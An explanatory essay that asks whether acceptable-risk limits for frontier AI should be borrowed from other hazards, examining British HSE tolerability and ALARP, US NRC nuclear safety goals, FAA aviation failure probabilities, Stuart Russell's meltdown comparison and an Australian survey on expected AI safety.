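# Should limits on AI risk match the limits set for other hazards?

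## Risk tolerances and the argument from consistency

Nuclear plants, airliners, pesticides and heart drugs can all kill people, and regulators have had to decide how much risk to allow from each. A risk tolerance is the highest level of risk that a regulator, a company or a society will accept from an activity. Tolerances differ greatly between hazards. People who argue about frontier AI, the most capable AI systems of the day, also use these tolerances to work out how large a chance of mass death, or even human extinction, is acceptable in building such systems.

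Limits on the yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people can differ by a factor of 100,000. Britain's Health and Safety Commission set the limit for the transport of dangerous substances at 1 in 10,000 and called anything above it unacceptable. The Swiss Federal Office for the Environment set the equivalent limit for fixed installations and tunnels at 1 in a billion. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites both figures from a survey of such limits.

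In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction from AI within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize and helped found the field, told the BBC that 10% was "a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Spread evenly over ten years, 10% comes to about 1% a year. That is a hundred times the British limit for an event that would kill a thousand people, and extinction would kill some eight billion.

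Axios observed that almost nobody would tolerate such odds from a plane, a drug or a reactor. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes the same argument with numbers in the interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025). He suggests that people might accept a 1 in 10 million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year, and infers that an acceptable chance of extinction must lie between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He concludes that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". But starting from the British transport limit would give a much looser rule, and somebody impressed by the gap between the British and Swiss limits might reject both numbers.

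### Individual risk, societal risk and ALARP

A risk threshold is a risk tolerance expressed as a likelihood and severity of harm, such as one death in a million people a year. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of AI ability, in biology or hacking for example, that trigger extra safeguards. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) object that this approach mainly captures the possibility of harm and often neglects the outside conditions that make harm more or less likely. People borrow risk limits from other industries because a company can know that its model has crossed a capability threshold and still have no view on how many deaths, at what likelihood, would be too many.

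Most of the limits that people borrow from other hazards apply to either individual risk or societal risk. Individual risk is the yearly chance that a hazard kills one particular person, for instance someone who lives half a mile from a chemical plant. Societal risk is the yearly chance that a single event kills at least a given number of people. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which licensed the country's nuclear plants, explained the reason for the distinction in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992). People take one accident that kills a thousand more seriously than a thousand separate accidental deaths, partly because the large accident also disrupts society and raises questions about who was in charge. Some regulators therefore use an F-N criterion, a limit on societal risk that falls as the number of deaths rises and so appears as a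 downward-sloping line on a graph of frequency (F) against number killed (N).

Extinction is unusual because the two measures coincide. An event that kills everyone kills each person, so a 1% yearly chance of extinction adds 1% a year to every living person's individual risk of death. HSE's table of everyday dangers gives the same yearly risk for five hours of solo rock climbing every weekend, though climbers choose to take that risk.

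HSE also distinguished a "tolerable" risk from an "acceptable" one, which people will take pretty much as it stands. People tolerate a risk for the sake of some benefit, trusting that somebody has it under control and wanting it reduced further where possible. British regulators turn this attitude into a rule with three bands. They refuse an activity if its risk is above an upper limit, and ask for no further precautions if it is below a lower one. In between, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. ALARP has its legal root in Edwards v. The National Coal Board, a case about whether the owners of a coal mine could reasonably have secured the roof and sides of a road in it. According to HSE guidance, the Court of Appeal held that one must weigh the risk against the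 measures needed to remove it.

ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") matters to anyone who wants to apply a British risk limit to AI, because it requires operators to keep reducing risk even when it is already below the upper limit. They must add each further safety measure unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes.

### Units

HSE remarked that it would be meaningless to give the national average risk of dying in a hang-glider as 1 in 20 million, since hardly anyone hang-glides. A table at the back of the same document puts the risk for people who do at 1 in 670 a year. Three deaths a year among 2,000 hang-glider pilots in a country of 57 million would give both figures.

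Limits on risk can cause the same confusion. For example, if a regulator allows a fatal accident with a probability of "one in a million", the meaning of that limit depends on the unit it applies to.

| One in a million per... | What it comes to |
|---|---|
| year | 1 in a million a year |
| flight hour, for a fleet that flies 10 million hours a year | about 10 accidents a year |
| reactor-year, for the 35 or so reactors Britain had in 1992 | about 1 in 29,000 a year |
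| lifetime of 70 years | about 1 in 70 million a year |
| one-off decision | 1 in a million in total, with no yearly rate unless someone repeats the decision |

Between the flight hour and the lifetime lies a factor of 700 million.

It also matters whether a limit covers the whole hazard or only part of it. American regulators once set separate limits for three dangers of a rocket launch (explosive debris, toxic release and blast), each at 30 in a million. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which, as Koessler and colleagues note, left the total about the same. Anyone who had taken the old debris limit as the American limit for rockets would have been too strict by a factor of three. HSE similarly pointed out that the public bears the combined risk of all the reactors in a national programme, since any of them could cause a disaster. If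 a rule limited the risk from each AI company and five companies each reached that limit, the public would bear roughly five times the risk allowed for one.

Estimates of extinction risk from AI often don't specify a time period. Russell's "100,000 to a million times" would follow if AI now carried an extinction risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year. The same article gives AI company heads' estimates of a 10% to 25% chance of catastrophic harm, with no time period. Dividing such an estimate by a yearly limit for reactors produces a ratio that doesn't mean very much.

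A limit can also apply to either total risk or marginal risk, the amount that an AI system adds to some baseline. Koessler and colleagues prefer marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, rather than creating a new one, such as systems that escape human control. But AI developers use different baselines, comparing a new model with human performance, their own last model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that if the baseline keeps moving, total risk can climb while each step looks small.

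### Where the limits come from

According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators have mostly set their limits in one of three ways. Some look at the risks that people already accept, for example by driving. This method is appealing because it relies on what people do rather than on what experts think they should want. But people accept risks for themselves that they won't accept from a neighbour's factory. HSE, which used the method, conceded that the public demands that risks from other people's activities be very low compared with the risks it chooses.

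Most regulators have copied their risk limits from other industries or other countries, and many now share the same limit on individual risk, one in a million a year. Because of this copying, their agreement is weaker evidence that the limit is right than it would be if several regulators had reached it separately. The copying has not produced a shared limit on societal risk.

Weighing costs and benefits is the least common way to set risk limits. Shipping regulators tried it using figures from aviation. They calculated aviation's benefit per death, using company revenue to measure benefit, and applied that ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues think that AI may need its own cost-benefit analysis because its benefits may be unlike those of any other industry. They add that revenue would miss many of those benefits, such as advances in basic science. Ziosi and colleagues are less hopeful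 because cost-benefit analysis copes badly with deep uncertainty and with harms that nobody can price. Copying limits from other industries therefore remains attractive, if only because cost-benefit analysis is so hard.

### The argument in steps

A regime for another hazard whose risk tolerance someone borrows for AI is a precedent. The argument that carries the number across is a consistency argument, and written out in full it goes like this:

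1. Under regime R, regulators tolerate risk r from some hazard.
2. Their tolerance is justified.
3. AI resembles that hazard in the respects that matter.
4. Regulators should treat like risks alike.
5. So AI may impose risk up to r; or, so AI must stay below r.

Both endings describe the same ceiling. People who believe that AI's risk is below it use the argument to justify permission, and people who believe that the risk is above it use the argument to justify prohibition. These two uses depend on premise 2 in slightly different ways. If the regulators of R have been too lax, the argument for permission fails, but the argument for prohibition still holds and the ceiling should be even lower. If the regulators have been too strict, the argument for prohibition fails.

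Premise 1 looks like a plain statement of fact, and people who dispute it disagree about whether regulators really tolerate r. Quoting a British ceiling without mentioning ALARP misstates what they tolerate, and so does confusing reactor-years with years.

People who compare safety spending across hazards dispute premise 2, that the tolerance is justified. In *Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety*, the philosopher Jonathan Wolff describes their complaint that quantitative methods show the same resources could reduce overall risk by more, so some current regulation is irrational. If they are right, a limit borrowed from another hazard may repeat an old mistake. Other critics reply that such calculations leave out "societal concern", so uneven limits could be sensible. Wolff himself finds the current forms of quantified risk assessment inadequate.

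Most of the difficulty lies in premise 3, that AI resembles the hazard whose limit is borrowed. Choosing a precedent places AI in a reference class, a group of hazards to which it supposedly belongs, and people disagree about which features count. The philosopher Hansson holds in *Seven Myths of Risk* (2000) that consent and who gets the benefits matter as well as the size of the risk. *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, also by Hansson, gives the example that risking one's own life to earn a fortune differs from risking somebody else's, even at identical odds. Extinction is hard to compare with other hazards for another reason. Safety engineers usually combine the probability of a hazard with its severity, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers might argue that an AI system is safe, notes that the severity of an existential catastrophe would appear to be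 infinite. If it is, multiplying probability by severity makes a chance of one in ten as bad as one in ten billion, and limits from aviation or chemicals can't solve that problem.

Hansson also rejects premise 4 in its plainest form. The fifth of his seven myths is that every sector should decide on safety measures by the same standards, an idea he calls a "technocratic dream". Traffic safety belongs with town planning and workplace safety with labour law, so a uniform calculation would override the way each sector makes its decisions. Regulators tend to want something milder. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) lists consistency among the principles of good regulation, meaning that a regulator should take a similar approach in similar circumstances, and adds that this "does not mean uniformity". Few would object to that principle, but applying it requires deciding which circumstances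 are similar, which returns the dispute to premise 3.

A cruder version of the argument skips the middle premises: people accept X, Y is a smaller risk than X, so people should accept Y. Hansson (2004), in *Fallacies of risk*, named this the sheer size fallacy. For example, people are told to put up with a chemical because lightning is more likely to kill them. But nobody chooses between the chemical and lightning, so the comparison doesn't settle whether to accept the chemical. The chemical should be compared with whatever could replace it, and benefits count as well as risks because people accept or reject the whole package. For AI, that would mean comparing a planned system with a later one, a safer one or none at all. The climate scientist Curry (2013), who reprinted the passage in *Fallacies of risk*, pointed out that such fallacies can work in either direction. "Nobody would accept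 this from an aeroplane" makes the reverse inference, that a risk from AI is unacceptable because people would reject it elsewhere. The full argument is stronger because premises 2 to 4 are meant to supply what the cruder version lacks, though whether they succeed depends on the precedent.

People can draw three conclusions from these widely varying limits. The first is that rules for AI should be as lenient as those of the laxer regimes, because it would be unfair to forbid in one industry what society tolerates in another. Given estimates like Hubinger's, defending this conclusion requires either a far lower estimate of the danger or a precedent in which people take large risks for large benefits, as patients do. The second, Russell's, is the opposite: AI must meet standards at least as strict as the strictest, because more is at stake. The third is that limits differing by a factor of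 100,000 offer no guidance, so AI's limit should be set without reference to any of them. Somebody would still have to choose the number, and HSE thought that the final judgement belonged to the people who have to bear the risk, not to experts alone.

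## Nuclear power: safety goals set against everyday risks

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses America's civilian reactors, and for decades neither it nor its predecessor had a numerical standard for acceptable risk. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required "adequate protection" of the public without defining it, so engineers made pessimistic assumptions about a set of hypothetical accidents and added layers of protection until they judged that a plant posed no "undue risk". According to the NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, nobody had a method for calculating a reactor's overall risk until 1975.

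The NRC began working on numerical safety goals after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, when part of a reactor core melted. AI regulation may also follow an accident. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, Stuart Russell writes that the head of one big AI company expects no effective regulation without "a Chernobyl-scale disaster".

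The NRC's expert advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, sent it a first draft of safety goals in 1980. For each danger, they proposed an upper limit that no plant should exceed and a lower goal to aim for. They also wanted operators to keep risk "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), the American counterpart of Britain's ALARP. To meet that standard, a plant should spend up to $1 million to avert a later death from cancer and up to $5 million to avert an early death.

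To decide how many cancer deaths a reactor should be allowed to cause, the committee looked at deaths from coal. It estimated that pollution from a coal plant killed between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, which is a little more than a large power station generates in a year. It proposed that a nuclear plant generating the same amount should cause no more than 10 cancer deaths, the lowest figure in its estimate for coal, and should aim for fewer than two.

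In *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, the engineer Chauncey Starr (1981) based his limits instead on the risks of ordinary life. He estimated that people normally accept about a 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year from routine living, and proposed this as the upper bound for a neighbour of a nuclear plant. He said designers should aim for 1 in 100 million. The paper's abstract also gives this target as 0.1 deaths a year per million people, which is 1 in 10 million, so one of the two figures must be wrong. Starr described the target as roughly a hundredth of the smallest risk that everyone faces from natural hazards.

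The wide gap between bound and target allowed for mistakes in the calculations. If a designer aims for a risk of 1 in 100 million and is wrong by a factor of 1,000, the plant still poses a risk of only 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the bound. Starr also thought that a plant's owners would often want more safety than the public did, because a serious accident would destroy their investment. He wanted the NRC to concentrate on measures that protect the public but not the plant, such as remote sites and containment buildings. AI developers have a similar reason to stop their models from failing customers, but less reason to pay for protection against harms that fall on everyone else.

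### The final goals and the working limits

The NRC published a proposal in 1982, tested a revised version for two years starting in 1983, and adopted its final policy in August 1986. The policy's two qualitative goals are that nobody should bear "significant additional risk to life and health" from a nuclear plant, and that the risk to society should be comparable to or less than the risk of generating electricity by competing means. The NRC set the threshold for "significant" at 0.1% of the risk that people already face, though many industry commenters had wanted 1%.

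| | Accidental death | Death from cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts | average person within 1 mile of the site boundary | population within 10 miles of the site |
| Limit | 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents | 0.1% of the risk from all other causes of cancer |
| Limit as a yearly probability | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 500,000 |
| Existing risk that this implies | 1 in 2,000 a year | 1 in 500 a year |

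The yearly probabilities come from industry guidance that the NRC endorsed in 2020. The limit on accidental death is 200 times stricter than Starr's upper bound. Strangely, the method would allow reactors to pose more risk if America's roads became more dangerous.

Both limits measure individual risk, so they lack some things that someone borrowing them for AI might expect, such as a limit on the risk to society as a whole. The 1983 version applied the cancer limit to everyone within 50 miles, but the advisory committee pointed out that this was still not a societal limit because it ignored how many people lived there. The committee's own draft had given somewhat more weight to accidents that kill many people at once, but the final limits did not. The NRC has therefore never specified in these goals how much rarer an accident that kills 10,000 people should be than one that kills ten.

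The 1983 policy also left out sabotage and the theft of nuclear material, because the NRC saw no basis for measuring those risks. It intended to keep them very low by other means. For AI this is a large omission, because goals that cover only accidents exclude deliberate harm, such as someone using a model to attack a power grid or make a pathogen.

In daily work the NRC mostly uses limits on what happens inside the plant, which are easier to calculate than deaths outside it:

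- Damage to the reactor core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation.
- A large release of radioactivity before people nearby can evacuate should happen less than once in 100,000 reactor-years.
- A large release of any kind should happen less than once in a million reactor-years.

NRC staff spent several years trying to define a "large release" and gave up in 1993, after finding that any definition would make the third limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the limits on deaths. The second limit has a firmer basis, because staff used existing risk studies to calculate how rare an early release must be to keep accidental deaths within the 0.1% limit. AI companies' capability thresholds are not based on a calculation of this kind.

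The NRC uses these goals to judge whether its detailed rules on design, construction and operation are strict enough. An operator gets a licence by complying with those rules. None of the numbers is itself a licence condition, because the NRC decided in 1990 that risk calculations were still too uncertain to be used that way.

### Russell's comparison with a meltdown

Russell starts from a tolerable meltdown rate of 1 in 10 million a year and arrives at a tolerable extinction rate of 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion a year. His conclusion that AI is far too dangerous to allow also depends on an estimate of AI's risk. He doesn't state one, but his ratio implies about 1 in 1,000 a year.

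Russell's meltdown figure is not an NRC limit. The NRC's limit on core damage is a thousand times looser and would allow about one damaged core a century across the roughly one hundred American reactors. Even the NRC's guideline for a large release, a much worse event, is ten times looser than Russell's figure. One of the two versions of Starr's design target is 1 in 10 million, but it applied to a neighbour's chance of dying, and the NRC adopted other numbers. Russell introduces his figure with "if we think", and he has used other figures. In a column for *The New World*, Tanit Koch reports him saying that people accept a one-in-a-million yearly risk of a meltdown because the benefit is clear and the safeguards are quantifiable.

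Russell doesn't explain in the interview why extinction should be only 10 to 100 times rarer than a meltdown. A meltdown may kill nobody, but even if a very bad one killed 8,000 people, extinction would kill a million times as many. A regulator who weighed events only by the number of deaths would therefore want extinction to be a million times rarer, at 1 in 10 trillion a year, and would find Russell's limit far too loose. Someone who looked only at individual risk would find it too strict, because the NRC's limit on accidental death, applied unchanged, would allow a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 2 million.

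Another justification for the extinction figure, in Koch's column, is that people might accept 1 in 100 million because an asteroid poses about that risk. But people put up with asteroids because they have had little choice, and a risk that nobody can avoid is a poor guide to how much more risk a company may add. Starr saw this and set his design target at a hundredth of the natural risk. Applying the same rule to asteroids would give 1 in 10 billion.

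The estimate of AI's own risk is the weakest part of the comparison. Engineers calculate the chance of a meltdown by listing the ways that pumps, valves and operators can fail and combining the probabilities. Even these results can change a lot when they are recalculated. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a group that campaigns for stricter nuclear safety, describes two plants in Tennessee with the same design and owner. In the first calculations, an accident was about 13 times more likely at Watts Bar than at Sequoyah, but in later ones it was only twice as likely. Company heads who put the risk from AI at 10% or 25% have no comparable model to support their figures. In Koch's version, Russell compares a risk of about one in ten with his limit of 1 in 100 million, which makes AI ten million times too dangerous.

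Russell's exact ratio therefore shouldn't count for much, but his conclusion doesn't depend on it. Even if the loosest number on the NRC's list, 1 in 10,000 a year for core damage, were applied to extinction with no extra caution, an AI risk of 1 in 1,000 a year would be ten times too high, and the 1% a year implied by Hubinger's estimate would be a hundred times too high. To reject Russell's conclusion, someone would have to argue that the real risk is far below these estimates, or that AI's benefits justify a greater risk than any reactor's benefits could.

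Russell wants developers to prove, before they release a system, that the risk of losing control of it is below a set threshold. He has also asked governments to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence", as NDTV reports. The first demand goes beyond what the NRC requires for reactors. If regulators treated AI as the NRC treats nuclear power, they would choose a goal, write detailed rules to meet it, and license developers who complied. The rules would still have to be good enough to meet the goal, and nuclear engineers had been writing theirs for thirty years before the NRC settled on its goals.

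### Who chose the nuclear limits

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute also appeal to the nuclear precedent. They argue that nuclear engineers in the Cold War set risk limits that people still use to judge weapons and other safety-critical systems, and that AI companies are now displacing those limits. They say the companies cite an arms race with China and "speculative" existential risks to justify rapid adoption, especially by the military, and in doing so decide for themselves how many deaths are acceptable.

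According to Khlaaf and Myers West, this happens partly through changes in vocabulary. In safety engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting, so someone must already have decided what "safe enough" means. Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind's safety framework treats the safety case as a source of targets, and that other proposals include promises to avoid "large-scale catastrophe" without a number or a definition. By contrast, the strictest of four levels in an established engineering scheme allows a safety system to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

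Khlaaf and Myers West's objection about missing numbers is sound whether or not one shares their view of existential risk. But they also hold that one can assess safety only for a specific use. This makes their method hard to apply to the danger that worries Russell, which comes from very general systems and might not depend on any particular use. They also disagree with Russell's wish to extend nuclear limits to the risk of extinction, because they think talk of extinction has helped companies escape such limits.

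They also claim that US safety limits came largely from "broad democratic deliberations" among elected representatives, regulators and experts. The NRC's history supports part of this. The agency held two workshops in 1981 with people from industry, universities and public interest groups, and invited public comment on its 1982 proposal. It then chose a limit ten times stricter than many in the industry wanted. But Congress had left regulators to define "adequate protection". A committee of experts wrote the first draft, and appointed commissioners made the final decision, without a vote by the public or Congress on the 0.1% figure.

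Khlaaf and Myers West's example of such a limit, Starr's pair of figures, is an awkward choice. Starr held that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with measuring the risk, but he proposed how much of it the public should bear while working as an engineer at an industry research institute. The NRC's process was much more open than a company writing its own safety framework. But officials and experts ran it, and people debating AI would be misled about how such questions have been settled if they remembered it as a decision made by the public.

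### Whether nuclear limits are too strict

Other people think regulators set such strict requirements for nuclear reactors that utilities burned coal instead, and more people died as a result. If they are right, copying nuclear limits for AI would repeat the mistake.

The committee's 1980 figures best support this argument. For the same amount of electricity, coal killed at least five and perhaps a hundred times as many people as the goal for nuclear power allowed. *Radiation Pollution and Cancer*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says that people receive hundreds of times more radiation from nature than from the nuclear industry, and that residents of Colorado receive over 50% more natural radiation than the average American. In 1990 the NRC noted that a sample of plants did better than its goals required, and remarked that this "may or may not reflect excessive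 conservatism in regulations".

If plants were already safer than the 0.1% limits required, those limits can't have held nuclear power back, and any excess burden came from the NRC's detailed rules. A critic could accept the NRC's goals entirely and still think its rules cost too much. Someone could also adopt the goals for AI without adopting the rules.

Strict rules may also have less effect than their wording suggests. In *UCS's Standard for Nuclear Power Safety*, the Union of Concerned Scientists says nearly four dozen operating reactors had never met fire protection rules the NRC adopted in 1981. This weakens the claim that the rules were crushing but doesn't refute it, since operators may have spent heavily on the rules they did meet.

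The comparison with coal is also incomplete. It estimates the harm for each reactor that a utility replaces with coal, but doesn't establish how many reactors the rules prevented or whether coal took their place. High interest rates, low demand or cheap gas could also have prevented reactors. To show that strict limits caused deaths, a study would have to separate the effect of the rules from these other factors.

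The argument still gives a reason to consider the harm of going without AI when setting a limit. The NRC's second goal compares nuclear power with other ways of making electricity, so the policy already allows for the fact that refusing one technology means using another. If strict rules delayed an AI system that would have cured diseases, the people who died waiting for it should be counted. But a rule that is too strict does its damage year by year, and a government that notices can relax it, whereas nobody could correct a rule after it had allowed extinction.

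### The review of the nuclear rules

The United States is now relaxing some of its nuclear rules. In May 2025 President Trump signed an order telling the NRC to "reconsider reliance on" the linear no-threshold model and ALARA, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains. The model assumes that any dose of radiation, however small, adds to the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. ALARA follows from the model, because if no dose is harmless, reducing even a permitted dose has some benefit.

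On 15 July 2026 the NRC published a proposal to keep the model but replace ALARA with specified precautions that operators would take, which become more demanding as doses approach the limit. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that the standards for workers and the public would not change and that "we're just removing the ambiguity". The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* adds that the agency proposed raising its dose limits for effluents, the radioactive material that plants discharge in normal operation.

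The proposal has not yet taken effect. In July the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) listed 31 December 2026 as the date for the final rule, but by September it listed 17 February 2027. A second proposal from July, on reactor licensing, oversight and siting, is going through the same process.

Most of the changes the government has completed by late 2026 are procedural. The NRC repealed some of its rules of practice in November 2025, as Morgan Lewis' *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025) describes, and made its mandatory licensing hearings more flexible from May 2026. The Department of Energy went further and dropped ALARA from its regulations, which cover its own reactors and some that contractors run, according to the American Institute of Physics. The safety goals of 1986 are a separate policy, and the NRC had not changed them when it published its history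 in August 2025.

In *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk*, the Union of Concerned Scientists objects that the NRC has confirmed the science behind ALARA while abandoning the rule. The objection has force because, under the linear model, a worker who receives half the permitted dose still runs half the added cancer risk of one who receives all of it. The NRC replies that its limits are already well below the levels associated with health effects, but the model it has kept implies that every dose carries some risk. A better defence would be that reducing doses below the limit costs more than it is worth, though ALARA already allowed for cost by requiring doses to be only as low as "reasonably" achievable.

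McDermott links the wider push for reactors to rising electricity demand from data centres and AI, so the AI industry's growth is one of the pressures behind the change in the nuclear precedent. If the NRC adopts its proposal in February, someone who borrows the American dose limits for AI could leave out the duty to reduce doses below those limits and still quote the rules correctly.

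## Civil aviation: one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, applies risk numbers more directly than the NRC does. A company that wants to sell a new airliner must show that any equipment failure that would stop the plane from flying on and landing safely is "extremely improbable". When engineers put a number on this, it is about one in a billion for each hour of flight. In the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current guidance on the rule, worse failures must be rarer:

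| Failure | What it might do | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | cause passengers physical distress, or make the crew's work much harder | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | kill or seriously injure a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | kill two or more people, usually destroying the plane | 1 in a billion |

Each step up in severity makes the limit a hundred times stricter, but the strictest limit starts at two deaths. A failure that would kill two people faces the same limit as one that would kill 300, so the scale doesn't show how much rarer an event that kills millions should be.

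The FAA describes an "extremely improbable" failure as one it doesn't expect to happen to any plane of that type during its working life. For example, 1,000 planes that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years would fly 90 million hours in total. A failure with a probability of one in a billion per hour would have about a 9% chance of happening at least once in that time.

The FAA requires more than a low calculated probability. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. The FAA also won't accept a calculated figure of one in a billion if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

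### Where the number came from

British regulators worked out the figure after setting standards for Concorde, the supersonic airliner, in the 1960s. Their reasoning, as the FAA describes it, had three steps:

1. Severe accidents happen about once in a million flight hours.
2. Roughly 10% of them result from the design of the aircraft's systems, so system failures should cause less than one severe accident in 10 million hours.
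3. An airliner has at most 100 different system failures that could be catastrophic, so each should happen no more than once in a billion hours.

In the third step, the regulators gave each possible failure an equal share because they found it impractical to analyse every hazard and check the total. The 10% was a rough estimate, and the 100 possible failures were an assumption. If they had assumed 1,000, the limit for each would be one in 10 billion flight hours.

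The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982 and has kept the number since. It says the figures are not goals for the accident rate, and it defends them by pointing to the safety record of planes designed under them. That defence is reasonable, but it depends on decades of flying, and an AI developer who borrowed the number would have no such record.

Applying one in a billion an hour to everything that could go wrong with AI also means using a limit that was set for one failure out of a hundred. The matching limit for all system failures together is one in 10 million an hour, and the British started from an accident rate of one in a million an hour. Even the strictest of these figures, one in a billion, comes to about 1 in 114,000 a year for an AI system that runs continuously.

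### What the rule leaves out

The rule covers systems such as hydraulics and electrics. Other rules cover airframe strength, handling and engine bursts. The FAA asks manufacturers to consider pilot error, but doesn't think anyone can usefully put a probability on it.

Software is also difficult because a programming error is there from the start and causes trouble whenever the wrong conditions arise, whereas a pump wears out at a rate engineers can measure. In 1998 an advisory group warned that the usual methods might miss dangers in complex, interconnected systems. Manufacturers therefore also use "development assurance", a disciplined process of checking requirements, design and code for errors.

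For emergency exits and lighting, the FAA requires particular design features instead of relying on probabilities, because so many things can lead to an evacuation that it couldn't define suitable scenarios.

An AI system that pursues the wrong goal is much more like a software error or a pilot's bad decision than a worn pump. Following aviation's example would therefore mean adopting its backups and its checks on the design process, and applying the one-in-a-billion figure only where developers had data to support it. This wouldn't necessarily be lenient, because the FAA wants extra caution in the analysis or the design when a manufacturer can't validate an important assumption.

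### The risk that passengers run

Flying has become far safer since the British made their calculations. Fortune (2025) reports that Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT found one death for every 13.7 million passenger boardings worldwide from 2018 to 2022, compared with one for every 350,000 from 1968 to 1977.

If the average flight lasts two hours, the recent figure is about one death per 27 million passenger-hours of flight. That covers every cause, including pilots and weather, and is already lower than the one severe accident per 10 million hours that the British allowed for system failures alone. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because some passengers survive severe accidents. Still, a limit borrowed from aviation's design standard would be looser than what airlines achieve.

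Airlines reached this level of safety after many crashes. *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (Higgins, 2025) puts the number of deaths in civil aviation accidents at about 185,000. Those crashes gave investigators wreckage to study and regulators reasons to change the rules.

Private flying is much more dangerous than airline flying. In recent years American general aviation, which includes private, business and training flights, has had roughly one fatal accident per 100,000 flight hours, ten times the rate of severe accidents that the British assumed for airliners in the 1960s. The FAA's design limits are also looser. Its 2011 guidance for the simplest single-engine planes allowed one catastrophic failure in a million flight hours, a thousand times the rate allowed for airliners.

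Private pilots choose the risk, and their crashes usually kill few other people. But European regulators plan to apply the one-in-a-billion limit even to small electric air taxis that carry passengers over crowded areas, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness, so the limit doesn't depend on aircraft size alone. If aviation is the precedent, a frontier AI developer is closer to an air taxi operator than to a private pilot, because most of the people at risk did not choose the risk.

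### The Boeing 737 MAX

A limit is useful only if someone applies it properly. Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, an automatic system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor had given it a false reading. Under the FAA's rule, this kind of failure should never happen in the life of an aircraft type, but it happened twice within two years of the plane's first commercial flight.

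The one-in-a-billion limit hadn't stopped this because Boeing had rated a false activation of MCAS as less than catastrophic, assuming that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. Congressional investigators later found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. The milder rating meant that MCAS faced a looser limit and could depend on one sensor.

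The FAA had also delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. In 2020 Congress told the agency to get clearer documentation from manufacturers about how systems can fail and how quickly pilots respond, and the 2024 guidance carries out that instruction.

This is a serious problem for applying aviation's limits to AI, because AI companies mostly decide for themselves how dangerous their models are. In *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, Özcan compared AI with aviation and three other industries. In those industries, government agencies commonly define acceptable risk and inspectors check compliance, while AI relied mainly on companies governing themselves. Boeing misjudged a hazard even though a regulator could ground its planes. An AI company that rates its own hazards without such a regulator could make the same mistake more easily.

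### What Australians said they wanted

Most people have never heard of the one-in-a-billion rule, but they know that flying is safe. In a survey of 933 Australians, 94% expected AI to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation (Noetel, *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, 2026). The University of Queensland, where Noetel is a psychologist, dates the survey's technical report to November 2025 (*New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap*, 2026).

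Noetel's article doesn't quote the question, which matters because "as safe as flying" could mean a precise risk of death or just "very safe". A respondent could also ask for airline safety without giving anything up for it. Other questions did mention a price:

- 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay.
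- Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.
- 72% wanted the government to put managing risks ahead of driving innovation.
- 74% worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than that it would regulate too much.

The answer about the 1% risk is hard to reconcile with the 94% who wanted airline safety. Noetel puts the risk of death on a commercial flight at 1 in 30 million, and 1% is 300,000 times that. If the other half of the sample would accept a 1% risk for a big enough reward, then at least 44% of respondents would accept it despite wanting airline safety. Support for the delay shows only that people prefer a 0.5% risk to a 5% risk, not that they find 0.5% acceptable.

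The last answer came from a question that made people choose between two worries, so it doesn't show how many thought the government would get the balance about right. The survey is good evidence that Australians want AI to be much safer than they think it is, but weaker evidence for any particular number.

Australia's government has since moved towards stricter rules. In November 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese proposed AI safety mandates (The AIMN, *Monash experts*, 2026).

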